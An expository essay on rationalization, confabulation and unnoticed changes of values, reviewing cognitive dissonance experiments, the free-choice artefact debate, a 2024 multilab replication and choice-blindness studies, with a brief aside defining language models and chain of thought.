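# Rationalization and motivated reasoning as unnoticed revision of one's values

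## What it means to revise a value without noticing

Rationalization means finding reasons for an act or conclusion that one reached on other grounds, and taking those reasons to be the real ones. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) note that clinical psychologists, including Jones in 1908 and Freud in 1911, were writing about it by the early twentieth century. Rationalization can leave a person with a false belief about the world, and it can also lead to a silent revision, which is a change in someone's values that they do not notice and would describe as no change.

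A man with two small children says that time with them comes first. He then accepts a job with better pay and constant travel. A year later he says that the quality of the time matters more than the quantity, and that he always thought so.

We can't tell from his words alone whether his values have changed. He may be saying something new, or believing something new about children. His values have changed only if he now gives his family less weight against his career. He may also be misremembering what he used to care about, and only that would keep him from noticing the change.

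### Values and attitudes

A value, as used here, is a lasting standard that guides a person's choices across many situations. This is close to the account of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of ten basic values researchers have tested in more than 80 countries. Schwartz (2022) also holds that each person ranks their values by importance. Almost any act serves some values and works against others, so the trade-off between them guides the act. For the father, the travelling job serves what Schwartz calls achievement but works somewhat against benevolence, and Schwartz's theory places those two in opposition.

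An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of one particular thing, such as the job or the airport hotel. *Balancing novelty and familiarity*, a study of tourists' values, explains that researchers measure how important a value is, but how favourable and how extreme an attitude is. If the father has grown fond of his job, his attitude has changed, but he might still resign next week if one of the children fell ill.

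Schwartz adds that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, except when an action pits one cherished value against another. The father presumably faced such a conflict the week of the job offer, but he doesn't face one on an ordinary Tuesday on the road a year later. If he doesn't think about his children during a sales meeting, that isn't a sign that his values have changed. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* distinguishes value states, the goals active at a given moment, from value traits, the goals a person holds across situations, and silent revision is a change in the traits.

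### Telling the changes apart

People adjust what they say to suit their listeners. The father may praise "quality time" to his new colleagues and tell his sister that he misses the children badly. To find out whether his values have changed, a researcher would compare his public statements with his private ratings of what matters to him from before and after he took the job, and compare both with what he does. If only his public statements have changed, he still holds the same values.

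The father's belief that "quality matters more than quantity" is partly a claim about child development, and a respectable one. In 2015 the sociologists Melissa Milkie, Kei Nomaguchi and Kathleen Denny found no strong relationship between how much time fathers spent with younger children and how the children fared, according to PRB's *Time with parents key for adolescents*. The findings suggested that time with parents might matter more in adolescence. Brookings' *Maternal time with children* objects that the study has serious technical flaws and contradicts a good deal of earlier research. So the father could have read about the question, changed his mind in good faith, and still put his children first.

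In *Rationalization is rational*, the psychologist Cushman (2020) describes a person who wants cookies and believes they are in the kitchen, but walks into the living room. To make sense of the walk, the person can revise a belief, deciding that the cookies are in the living room after all, or revise a desire, deciding that they never wanted cookies.

The father's ratings of the factual claim, before and after, would show whether his belief has changed, and a later choice would show whether anything else has. Suppose the company now offers him a promotion that would also take up his undisturbed weekends. If he still puts his children first and merely thinks that a few good hours are enough for them, he has strong reason to refuse, because the promotion would take those hours away.

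The natural way to measure how the father weighs his values is to have him rate the importance of each one before the job and again a year into it. Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020), in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, used a scale from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The rating of a single value can mislead on its own. Suppose the father rates ten values before the job, with family at 7, career at 4 and an average of 5. A year later, career has risen to 7 and his other ratings are the same. He can truthfully say that his family matters as much to him as ever, but it no longer outranks his career. Researchers often subtract each person's average from each of that person's ratings, which makes the shift visible. Family goes from 2 points above his average to 1.7 above, and career goes from 1 below to 1.7 above.

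His ratings are self-reports, so they have to be checked against his later choices. Choosing his career once proves little, since he may have needed the money to pay a mortgage. Repeated choices in favor of his career are better evidence, if they include some where he would have lost almost nothing by refusing.

The new weighting also has to last to count as a revised value. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe an experiment by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner (2002) in which people assessed college applicants and then ranked the admission criteria. Participants who had scored high on a measure of prejudice tended to rank board scores above school achievement when a Black applicant had low board scores, and to do the opposite when a Black applicant had weaker school achievement. Weights that change from case to case in this way are used to justify a verdict, so they don't show that anyone's standards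 have changed.

When people are asked whether their values have changed, their answers can be no more accurate than their memories. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, used a stronger design that recorded beliefs in advance. Early in a semester, students rated on a nine-point scale how far they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Seven to eleven weeks later, 128 students with firm views read a one-sided text on the subject and rated their belief again. After the experimenter collected that sheet, they tried to reproduce their original rating on a new one.

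Wolfe and Williams scored the answers so that lower numbers meant stronger agreement with the student's original view, whichever side that was. Students who read a text against their own view moved from an average of 2.23 to 4.02. When asked to recall their first answers, they gave an average of 3.58 instead of 2.23, so their recollections had shifted about three quarters as far as their beliefs. A second experiment, with 117 students, had almost the same results, with averages of 2.18 before reading, 3.92 after, and 3.48 recalled.

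On average, then, these students kept some trace of having changed, so a change can go partly unnoticed. The experiment also concerned a factual belief, and a text persuaded the students, not their own conduct. Wolfe and Williams cite similar results for attitudes, including a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman in which high-school students shifted their views on bussing for racial integration after a group discussion, then remembered their old views as closer to the new ones. The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people reconstruct a past attitude by starting from the present one and asking whether such attitudes change. If they assume not, they conclude that they felt the same way in the past.

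Misremembering an earlier rating is not enough to show that someone has revised a value without noticing. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports an experiment on choice blindness, which is people's failure to notice that a choice presented as theirs is not the one they made. Participants recalled their earlier ratings exactly in only about 46% of trials, even where nobody had tampered with anything. Errors suggest revision only if they lean towards the person's present view, and even then the person may know which way they have changed. *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, a study of people working from home, found that memories of earlier levels drifted, but people's sense of whether those levels had gone up or down stayed fairly reliable. A researcher should therefore ask the father for his old ratings and also whether anything has changed,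 and in which direction.

People asked whether their values have changed might well say yes, but the history they give can be wrong. In the first study by Foad and colleagues, 124 British undergraduates rated their past, present and future values, and they saw most kinds of value as growing in importance over time. They rated concern for others and personal success as rising together, whereas studies that follow people's values over time usually find that one falls as the other rises. Without an earlier rating to compare, it would be a mistake to assume that a particular change went unnoticed.

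### Three ways of getting one's reasons wrong

In motivated reasoning, the conclusion a person wants affects which evidence they look for and how they weigh it. This can start before the person acts. In the weeks before he accepts, the father reads about child development, stops when he finds an article that says hours don't matter, and never reads the criticism of it.

In the father's case, rationalization comes after the decision. He wanted the standing that came with the job, but he tells his wife, and himself, that he took it for the family's security. In Cushman's terms, he has acted and then made up the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational. Schwitzgebel and Ellis start from a favoured conclusion instead of an act, but their account is compatible with Cushman's because they treat rationalizing an action as rationalizing a belief about it, for instance that it was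 not foolish.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis also offer two diagnostic questions. Would the person have held on to the conclusion if the justification had been unavailable, whether with another justification or none? Would the person have found the justification good enough without the preference? If a large new study showed that hours do matter, and the father then said that travel makes him a more interesting parent, the answer to the first question would be yes. For the second, his opinion of a neighbour in the same position would be a fair guide to what he would have thought of "quality time" if no company had ever called. Schwitzgebel and Ellis do not treat either test as a definition, since a rationalizer sometimes finds a perfectly good argument.

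Confabulation is a sincere but false account of one's own reasons or past. The father's "I always thought so" is confabulation if it contradicts his ratings from before the job. Confabulation needs no motive, because a man who has forgotten what he thought can fill the gap with what he thinks now. Rationalization, motivated reasoning and confabulation overlap in practice, and Cushman counts confabulation among the phenomena that centrally involve rationalization. None of the three is itself a change of value. The father could reason badly about the job, misstate why he took it, misremember his old opinions, and still rank his children first.

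### Lying, weakness and open changes of mind

Several ordinary things can look like silent revision from outside.

| What happened | Weight of family against career | Memory of the earlier weight |
|---|---|---|
| He lies about his priorities | Unchanged | Accurate |
| He acts against a value he still holds | Unchanged | Accurate |
| He changes his mind openly | Lower | Accurate |
| He revises the value silently | Lower | Shifted towards the present |

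A liar knows that his account is false, so Schwitzgebel and Ellis count an account as rationalization only if it is at least minimally sincere. The man who acts against his own value typically knows that he is doing so. He feels guilty on Sunday evenings, and when a local job comes up he applies. An open change of mind shifts the weight he gives his values just as an unnoticed one does. The only difference is that he remembers his old priorities and can say, "I used to put them first, and now I want this more," which he and other people can then dispute.

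Lying and misremembering are harder to tell apart than the table implies. *Learning from the past* (Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues, 2023) describes a German study that asked people about the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and then, at the end of 2022, asked them to recall their answers. Vaccinated people tended to overestimate how much risk they had perceived and how far they had trusted science, and unvaccinated people tended to underestimate both. The distortion was strongest in people who saw their vaccination status as part of their identity. In a follow-up study, a substantial payment for correct recall reduced the distortion. Some people could evidently remember more accurately when they were paid to, which simple forgetting does not easily explain. That does not make them liars, but when the father says "I always thought so", he may be reporting a memory he has not tried very hard to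 check.

### From one act to the next

Silent revision, where it happens, begins when a person does or chooses something and then explains it. Their values shift to fit the explanation, and they bring the changed values to their next choice. The father takes the job and explains that the quality of his hours at home matters more than the number. Gradually he comes to care less about being at home, and when he is offered the promotion that would take his weekends, he judges it by his new standard and finds it reasonable.

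The sequence can stop early. Cushman distinguishes people who only tell a flattering story about what they did from people who come to believe it, and finds the believers much harder to explain. The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort said to arise when acts and attitudes conflict and to push one of them to change. Before-and-after ratings show the step from act to evaluation. In *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation*, participants wrote an essay on a proposal they had rated a week earlier. They rated it about half a standard deviation more favourably straight afterwards, and the shift was still there a week later. But these ratings measured an attitude to a single proposal, which can change considerably without any change in a standing priority like the father's.

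Similar questions arise for AI systems. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write text. Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the actions it tries and making high-scoring ones more likely. A chain of thought is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer.

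## How acting and choosing change attitudes

The psychologist Leon Festinger published his theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. It implies, against common sense, that the less you pay people to say something they don't believe, the more they will come to believe it.

Festinger and Carlsmith's *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959) describes someone who privately holds one opinion but, under pressure, has publicly stated the opposite. What this person knows they believe conflicts with what they know they said, and Festinger calls these two pieces of knowledge dissonant. But the person also knows why they said it. If somebody offered them money or threatened them, that knowledge fits with the statement, and Festinger calls it consonant.

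How much dissonance the person has in total depends on the balance. Festinger and Carlsmith write D for the sum of everything that conflicts with the statement and C for the sum of everything that fits it, and they take the total to be a function of

D / (D + C)

Suppose, with made-up weights, that D is 4. A small payment might add 1 to C, which gives 4/5, or 0.8. A large payment might add 12, which gives 4/16, or 0.25. The person who took the small payment is left with much more dissonance.

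People can reduce dissonance by changing their private opinion to match what they said. The pressure to do so is greatest when the payment was barely enough to make them say it.

### Paying people to lie

To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith recruited 71 male students at Stanford and had them do boring tasks for an hour. Each man spent half an hour repeatedly filling a tray with twelve spools and emptying it, then another half hour giving 48 square pegs a quarter turn each, over and over.

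The experimenter then pretended that the experiment was finished and said it compared people who came in knowing nothing with people who had first heard from a hired student that the tasks were fun. He said the student had just phoned to cancel, and asked the participant to stand in. He offered some men one dollar for this and others twenty. Those who agreed went into the next room and told a young woman that the tasks were interesting and enjoyable. The woman, who worked for the experimenters, objected that a friend had found the experiment boring, and most of the men denied that it was. A control group did the tasks but did not recommend them to anyone.

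Finally, an interviewer who didn't know each man's group asked him to rate how interesting and enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The interview looked like part of a separate survey by the psychology department. The average rating was −0.45 in the control group, −0.05 among the men paid twenty dollars, and +1.35 among the men paid one dollar.

The one-dollar men do not seem to have talked themselves into believing what they said by arguing harder. Festinger and Carlsmith secretly recorded the conversations, and raters who didn't know the payments scored them for content and persuasiveness. If anything, the twenty-dollar men were slightly more convincing.

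The experiment was small, though, with 20 men left in each group after Festinger and Carlsmith discarded the results of 11. Of those 11, five were suspicious, three refused the job, two told the woman the truth, and one demanded her phone number so that he could explain everything later. Seven came from the one-dollar group. A man who won't call the pegs interesting for a dollar may well have a firmer opinion of them than one who will, so the exclusions could have left that group with people whose opinions were easier to change.

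Psychologists call this kind of experiment induced compliance. Later versions mostly dropped the money and asked people to write a short essay against their own view. Experimenters tell some participants that they are free to decline and tell others simply to begin. Like the twenty dollars, the instruction to begin gives people an outside reason for what they wrote, so those who felt free to decline should change their attitudes more. The main rival explanation is Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people feel no tension between their attitudes and their behaviour, and instead infer their attitudes from their behaviour, as an observer would.

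### Choosing between two good things

The other classic experiment is closer to the father's situation, since he had to choose between two things he wanted. In Jack Brehm's 1956 study, as described in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?* (Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues, 2001), women rated how much they liked each of eight household appliances. Each woman was then offered two appliances she had rated almost equally and chose one to take home as payment. When she rated all eight again, she rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower.

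In the free-choice experiment, a woman chooses between two appliances, and afterwards the gap between her opinions of them widens in favor of the one she chose. This is called the "spreading" of the alternatives. According to Festinger, every good point of the rejected appliance and every fault of the chosen one conflicts with her decision, so she adjusts her opinion of both until the decision looks obvious. Researchers repeated the result for fifty years.

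Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the experiment would show spreading even if nobody's preferences changed, because ratings measure preferences only roughly and a choice gives the researcher more information about what the person already liked.

Suppose a woman rates a toaster and a kettle at 5 each. Her real liking is 5.5 for the toaster and 4.5 for the kettle, but the first rating didn't pick this up. When she has to choose, she takes the toaster 80% of the time and the kettle 20% of the time, because people's choices are a bit haphazard too. Now suppose that her second ratings are exactly right. If she took the toaster, the chosen item has gained half a point and the rejected item has lost half a point, so the researcher records a spread of +1. If she took the kettle, the same two ratings count the other way round, as −1. The average is

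0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

So the researcher finds that the items have moved 0.6 points apart after the choice, even though the woman's liking for the toaster and the kettle never changed. More generally, if she picks the item she really prefers with probability p, and the true gap in her liking for the two is g, the expected spread is (2p − 1) × g. It disappears only if she likes the two items equally or chooses by tossing a coin. The formula holds even if the second ratings are inexact, as long as they are right on average.

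Many experiments had a control group that rated everything twice without choosing in between, but this didn't solve the problem. Researchers usually dropped anyone in the choice group who had picked the item they first rated lower, which about a quarter of people do. They couldn't drop the same sort of people from the control group, because nobody there had chosen. The dropped participants were the ones whose first ratings were most likely to be inaccurate, so the two groups would differ even if dissonance had no effect.

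Chen and Risen's clearest example comes from a 2007 experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom with four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. A child who seemed to like three stickers equally chose between A and B. If the child took A, the next choice was between B and C. A child who prefers A to B must have one of three rankings: A-B-C, A-C-B or C-A-B. C is above B in two of them, so a child whose tastes never changed would pick B about a third of the time. Children in the experiment picked B 37% of the time, which is close to that. The researchers concluded that rejecting B had made it less attractive, because they expected children whose preferences hadn't changed to pick it 50% of the time.

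Chen and Risen also had participants rank fifteen art prints, and some participants ranked them a second time before choosing between two of the prints. The prints they went on to choose had already moved up in the second ranking, so the choice could not have caused the rise.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, argue that the general theorem behind Chen and Risen's objection is incorrect as stated, although they can recover a restricted form of it. Neither the toaster example nor the rankings that moved before the choice depend on the theorem. Chen and Risen claimed only that the classic experiment can't show whether choices change preferences, not that choices leave preferences unchanged.

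### People who forget what they chose

Lieberman and colleagues reported that people with amnesia changed their preferences to fit choices they couldn't remember, which, if correct, would be a striking case of unnoticed revision. They tested 12 patients who could form few or no new conscious memories and 12 people of similar age whose memory was normal for their years.

The patients and the comparison group ranked fifteen art prints, then chose which of two pairs they would rather hang at home. One pair was the prints they had ranked 4th and 10th, and the other was their 6th and 12th. After a distracting task, they ranked all fifteen again. The chosen and rejected pairs moved apart by an average of 2.33 places for the patients and 1.98 for the comparison group. The experimenters then asked which prints they had chosen. Of the prints they correctly picked out as part of the choice, the comparison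 group correctly remembered 91% as chosen or rejected, while the patients remembered 44%, which is no better than guessing.

Lieberman and colleagues concluded that people don't need to remember an act for it to change their attitudes. They also inferred that this change takes little conscious effort, based on a second experiment in which participants had to do a distracting task while choosing.

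But the experiment used the classic order of ranking, choosing and ranking again, so Chen and Risen's objection applies to it. People with stable tastes and rough first rankings would show spreading regardless of their memory. The equal shift in the two groups is what one would expect if nobody's preferences had changed. Lieberman and colleagues did have each person rank a second set of prints twice and found almost no spreading there. But nobody chose between those prints, so that set lacks the extra information about people's tastes that choices provide, and it can't show how much spreading this information produces.

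The result may still be right, but nobody can know from this design, so it would be a mistake to use it as proof that people change their preferences without noticing.

### Choices that reveal nothing

One way to avoid the objection is to prevent people's tastes from influencing their choices. In the formula above, p is then one half, and the artefact, the part of the spread that the method itself produces, is zero.

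In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) tricked 21 participants into thinking they had chosen between holiday destinations. The participants first rated 80 destinations from 1 to 6 by how happy they would be to go there. The experimenters then told them that the study was about subliminal decisions, and that two destinations would flash up for two milliseconds, too briefly to see. The participants were to press a button for the one they preferred. In fact, only strings of symbols flashed up. After each button press, two destinations appeared, with a star over the one the participant had supposedly chosen. In most trials, the participant had rated the two equally.

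Participants then rated the destinations again. They rated the ones they had "chosen" higher than before, while their ratings of the rejected ones didn't change. The effect was statistically significant but small, about a tenth of a point.

In a second experiment, with 19 people, a computer openly picked the destinations, and ratings did not change. Sharot and colleagues worried that the strings of symbols might have stirred people up, because they look like the ones newspapers print in place of swear words, so they repeated the computer version with the strings added, on 20 more people, and still found no change. It therefore seems that people must believe they made the choice for their ratings to change. But those who believed this also thought they were acting on an unconscious preference, so they may have treated the button press as a hint about their own taste. Sharot and colleagues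 accept that self-perception explains the results as well as dissonance does.

Such changes can last for years. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (2012), Sharot, Fleming and colleagues had the main group of participants choose between destinations, knowing what the options were. When participants chose between destinations they had rated equally, their ratings of the chosen one rose immediately and were still higher two and a half to three years later. The effects were very large, with a Cohen's d of 1.64 immediately and 1.34 at the follow-up. Cohen's d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

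Because these people could see what they were choosing, the 2012 experiment needed another way to deal with Chen and Risen's objection. In the comparison group, a computer made the first choices, and the participants made their own only after all the ratings. Their ratings of the places they would eventually choose had also gone up in the first session, which is the artefact Chen and Risen described. The rise was smaller than in the main group, so Sharot and colleagues concluded that choosing itself had contributed to the rise in the main group.

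I would be a mistake to lean hard on this.

Only nine people in each group came back. The comparison group also made their own choices about three years after the first ratings. Choices made that late are a poorer guide to someone's original tastes than choices made within minutes, so the artefact may be larger than it looks. The participants also never went on any of the holidays. Sharot and colleagues cite a 1971 study by Vroom and Deci in which people's inflated opinion of what they had chosen shrank once they had experienced it, although their low opinion of the rejected option persisted. The father has spent a year staying in airport hotels, and that experience may have affected his view of the job more than choosing it did.

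Like Sharot's experiments, a 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman and colleagues, which pooled free-choice studies designed to avoid the artefact, also found that choosing changes preferences.

### Thirty-nine laboratories and a tuition rise

Chen and Risen's problem affects induced-compliance experiments less, because nearly everyone does what the experimenter asks and the researcher doesn't sort people by their choices. The weakness of these experiments was small samples. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) based their test on a 1983 experiment in which Croyle and Cooper asked students to argue for banning alcohol on campus. That experiment had ten people in each group and an effect size of 2.40, whereas meta-analyses of induced compliance had found averages of 0.81 and 0.51.

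Vaidis and colleagues registered the replication's design and main analyses before collecting the data. They recruited 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In 37 of the laboratories, students rated several university policies at least a week before the main session. Most laboratories used a policy of raising tuition fees, which students disliked.

At the main session, students learned that a university committee was considering the policy and wanted arguments on both sides. It already had enough arguments against, so the experimenter asked them to spend five minutes writing only arguments in favour. In the high-choice group, the experimenter reminded students that taking part was "completely up to you" and had them sign a form to that effect. In the low-choice group, the experimenter just told them to start. A third group was also told they were free to decline, but wrote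 about other topics that future committees should look into. The experimenters didn't know which kind of essay a high-choice student was writing. Immediately afterwards, everyone rated the policy from 1 to 9, with higher numbers meaning more support.

After exclusions, the main comparison of attitudes included 3,822 students. The averages are below, and the change covers only students who gave both ratings.

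| | For the policy, high choice | For the policy, low choice | Neutral essay, high choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support before the essay (1–9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support after the essay (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The choice manipulation made high-choice students feel much freer, but it made no detectable difference to their attitudes. The effect size for support after the essay was −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.10 to 0.04, which rules out effects close to those in the earlier literature. The study had enough participants to detect an effect of 0.20 quite reliably.

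Students who had argued for the policy supported it more than students who had written the neutral essay, with a modest effect size of 0.26, or 0.31 for the change since the first rating. Support in the neutral group also rose by about half a point, for unclear reasons, so arguing for the policy accounts for only about half of the one-point rise in the high-choice group. Without such a comparison group, the effect of arguing can easily look bigger than it is. The average student still strongly opposed the fee rise afterward.

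Earlier researchers had often excluded participants who refused to write the essay or included arguments for their own side, and such people are likely to have the strongest views. Vaidis and colleagues kept them in the main analysis of their replication, but also checked whether excluding them changed the result. The exclusions removed 11% of the high-choice essay writers and 6% of the low-choice ones, and the two groups still didn't differ.

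Dissonance may explain why writing the essay changed attitudes, because students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than the neutral group. Vaidis and colleagues take this as evidence against self-perception, which involves no discomfort. But if discomfort had driven the change, the most uncomfortable students should have moved furthest, and in the high-choice group greater discomfort went with less support for the policy. The students may instead have persuaded themselves, since someone who has to think of three reasons for higher fees might find one of them quite good. The discomfort could then be a side effect of arguing for something they disliked.

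### The argument over the replication

Several psychologists responded to the replication, and many of the researchers who ran it replied in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that the low-choice students rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. If those students felt fairly free, they may also have felt plenty of dissonance, and both groups would then change their attitudes equally. Pauer and colleagues added that people now expect to have a choice, partly because they keep reading in consent forms that they have one.

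Sleegers and colleagues reviewed the literature and agreed that the low-choice group felt freer than low-choice groups in most earlier studies. But nine of those studies had reported even higher felt freedom and still counted as support for the theory. Also, if more freedom meant more attitude change, a two-point gap in felt freedom should have produced at least some difference in attitudes. The criticism therefore works only if extra freedom makes no difference above some threshold, and most of the low-choice students were already over it. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about whether such a threshold exists.

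Pauer and colleagues also reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer changed their attitudes more. Sleegers and colleagues argue that this correlation could have another cause, because students who hated the idea of higher fees would both resist changing their minds and feel pushed into writing the essay. The reanalysis also found the opposite pattern in the neutral group, and it is not clear why dissonance theory would predict that.

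Other suggestions included that the essays were too long or that the pandemic had disturbed the sessions. Sleegers and colleagues reply that the theory already allows for other ways of getting rid of dissonance, such as deciding that the matter is trivial, and that each new exception makes the theory harder to disprove. They don't claim to have refuted it, since they tested only one procedure and others might still support it.

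Their survey of earlier induced-compliance studies is in some ways more damaging than the replication. Most of the studies had between 10 and 25 people per group, and the largest had 70, compared with more than 1,200 in the replication. None of the earlier studies was preregistered. When samples are that small and journals prefer positive results, most published effects will be too large, and a long record of successes is much weaker evidence than it seems.

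### Conscripts and failed prophecies

A later commentary, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, looks for evidence outside the laboratory in studies of military conscription, research that followed fraternity members through hazing, and new archival work on *When Prophecy Fails*, the book in which Festinger and two colleagues described a group whose predicted flood never came. The commentary concludes that people don't generally come to justify what others force them into, that hazing doesn't predict greater solidarity, and that cults tend not to survive a failed prophecy.

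These cases matter because the stakes are real, but they don't all test the same thing. Conscripts serve under threat of punishment, which gives them a strong reason to comply, a large C in Festinger's formula. A conscript can explain his service by saying that he had no choice, so the theory would predict little dissonance and little change in attitude. If he doesn't come to like the army, that is little evidence against the theory. Hazing is a fairer test, because students join fraternities voluntarily and could leave. If suffering for a group made people value it more, hazed students should come to value their fraternities more.

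### From fees and holidays to values

The evidence supports a weaker claim than textbooks used to make. People who argue for something they oppose tend to become a little less opposed to it, and people who choose something probably come to like it a little more. Discomfort may contribute, but the replication found no good evidence that it drives the change. Being free to refuse doesn't seem to matter much either.

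Doing the thing oneself may be what matters, which would reconcile that last point with Sharot's results, in which people had to believe they had made the choice themselves. The low-choice students in the replication still came up with the arguments and typed out the essays, and they lacked only a reminder that they could say no. In Sharot's computer condition, people had no part in the decision. This explanation would also fit the father, who took the job himself and has been finding arguments for it ever since, whether or not he felt free to turn it down.

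Still, almost all the attitudes measured in these experiments are to fairly minor things, such as a task with spools and pegs, a kitchen appliance or a hypothetical holiday. Tuition fees matter more to students, but a student who becomes half a point less hostile to a fee rise may care as much as before about whether poorer people can afford to study.

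## How people defend choices they did not make

Sharot's experiment with holiday destinations suggests that a false belief about a choice may be enough to shift an attitude. How much this matters in ordinary life depends on how easily people form such beliefs and on what happens when someone asks them to explain the choice.

### Reasons that cannot be right

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people tended to pick the one on the far right. They explained their choice by praising the knit or the quality. Nobody mentioned the pair's position, and when Nisbett and Wilson asked whether it could have made a difference, almost everyone said no.

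*The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) describes another of their experiments, in which two groups watched the same film, one with loud construction work outside the room. That group said the noise had made the film less enjoyable, yet they rated it as highly as the other group did.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what causes their judgements, so they settle on a plausible cause, much as a bystander would. For example, they might blame noise for their low opinion of a film because noise usually does spoil a film, or say they chose a pair of stockings for its quality because that is usually why people buy stockings.

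A person can be wrong about what caused a choice without being wrong about what they value. A woman who says she chose the last pair of stockings because it was softer is mistaken about why she chose it, but she may be right that she likes soft stockings. The last pair may even have felt softer to her because of its position, in which case she described her experience correctly but left out a cause.

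The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga found a more extreme case in the 1970s. Surgeons had cut the nerve fibres joining the two halves of a patient's brain to control his epilepsy. Gazzaniga and his student Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half, which handles speech, and a snowy scene to the right half, which controls the left hand. The patient was asked to point to related pictures and chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

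He could not put the snow into words, so he gave an explanation that fitted what he could see, which is a very pure form of confabulation. The case shows that people can sincerely invent a reason. But because his condition was rare and he was only matching pictures, it doesn't show how often healthy people do this or whether it affects what they care about.

Moral judgements are closer to values. In an unpublished study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told students about a brother and sister who have sex once. They use contraception, enjoy it, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong, citing inbreeding or emotional damage. The interviewer then reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many students gave up their reasons but kept their verdict, and some said they couldn't explain it and just knew. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding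 and takes it as a sign that people reach a verdict before they look for reasons.

Edward Royzman, Kwanghun Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) checked whether people believed the story. Many didn't accept that the brother and sister would come to no harm, despite the interviewer's assurances. Someone who doubts this still has a good reason to condemn the act, even if the interviewer has dismissed it. Once Royzman and colleagues accounted for such doubts and other remaining reasons, they found that hardly anyone condemned the act without a reason.

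Even if Haidt is right, dumbfounding is a poor model of silent revision, because the students' reasons change but their verdict does not. In silent revision, the new reasons would have to change the verdict too. To test for that, a researcher needs to have people argue sincerely for something they didn't choose, then measure what they want afterwards.

### How to switch a choice

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues at Lund University used a card trick to study how people defend choices they did not make. The experimenter holds up two cards, each with a photograph of a woman's face, and asks which woman is more attractive. Each card has a second one behind it with the other woman's face. After a few seconds the experimenter lays the cards face down, and the participant points to one. The experimenter slides a card across the table and asks the participant to pick it up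 and explain the choice.

The experimenter usually slides over the card the participant chose. On some trials, though, the experimenter slides over the hidden card and sweeps the chosen one out of sight, so the participant ends up holding a picture of the face they rejected.

Participants detected at most 26% of these switches, even counting people who only said afterwards that they had noticed something. The rest of the time, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. They mentioned the woman's smile or dark hair, and one man said he liked her earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any. According to Strandberg, almost all participants said before the debriefing that they would notice such a switch.

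Nisbett and Wilson could only compare groups, so they couldn't tell which shoppers an item's position had swayed. With the card trick, the researcher knows that a particular explanation can't be the real reason for a particular choice. The explanation may still reflect a real preference, since the man who mentioned earrings may well like them.

In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) had 180 shoppers in a Swedish supermarket taste two jams and smell two teas. Each jam jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, with a different jam in each half. While the shopper was rating a jam, an experimenter closed the jar and turned it upside down. The shopper then tasted the "chosen" jam again and explained what was better about it. Fewer than half of the shoppers noticed the switch, even when it was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

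Hall and colleagues expected people to pay more attention if they could take their chosen product home. The promise of a gift made no difference for jam. For tea, people who were promised the gift detected fewer of the switches (20%, compared with 46% without the promise), and nobody has a good explanation for this.

People may not care much about jam or strangers' faces. James Moore and Patrick Haggard made this criticism in 2006 and suggested testing moral decisions instead, so Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg did that in a 2012 study. People rated how far they agreed with moral statements in a questionnaire on a clipboard. Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When people folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off. When they turned back to the first page, their ratings were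 beside statements that now had the opposite meaning. For example, someone who had strongly agreed that buying sex where it is legal is morally reprehensible now appeared to have strongly agreed that it is morally defensible.

The experimenter asked people to read the statement aloud, confirm that they agreed with it, and explain why. Many defended it at length.

Strandberg describes the next study, which took place in the last month before a Swedish general election. While 162 people rated twelve issues that divided the two main coalitions, an experimenter secretly filled in a second set of answers, then glued it over theirs. Participants explained some of the altered answers, and the experimenter added up the whole survey to show which coalition they agreed with. The total favoured the coalition they had not planned to vote for, and 92% accepted that total as their own. About 45% then moved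 their voting intention in that direction, including 10% who switched coalitions and 19% who went from firm support to undecided.

| What people chose or rated | Switches noticed or corrected |
|---|---|
| Faces (2005) | 26% at most |
| Jam (2010) | 33% |
| Tea (2010) | 32% |
| Moral principles (2012) | about 40% |
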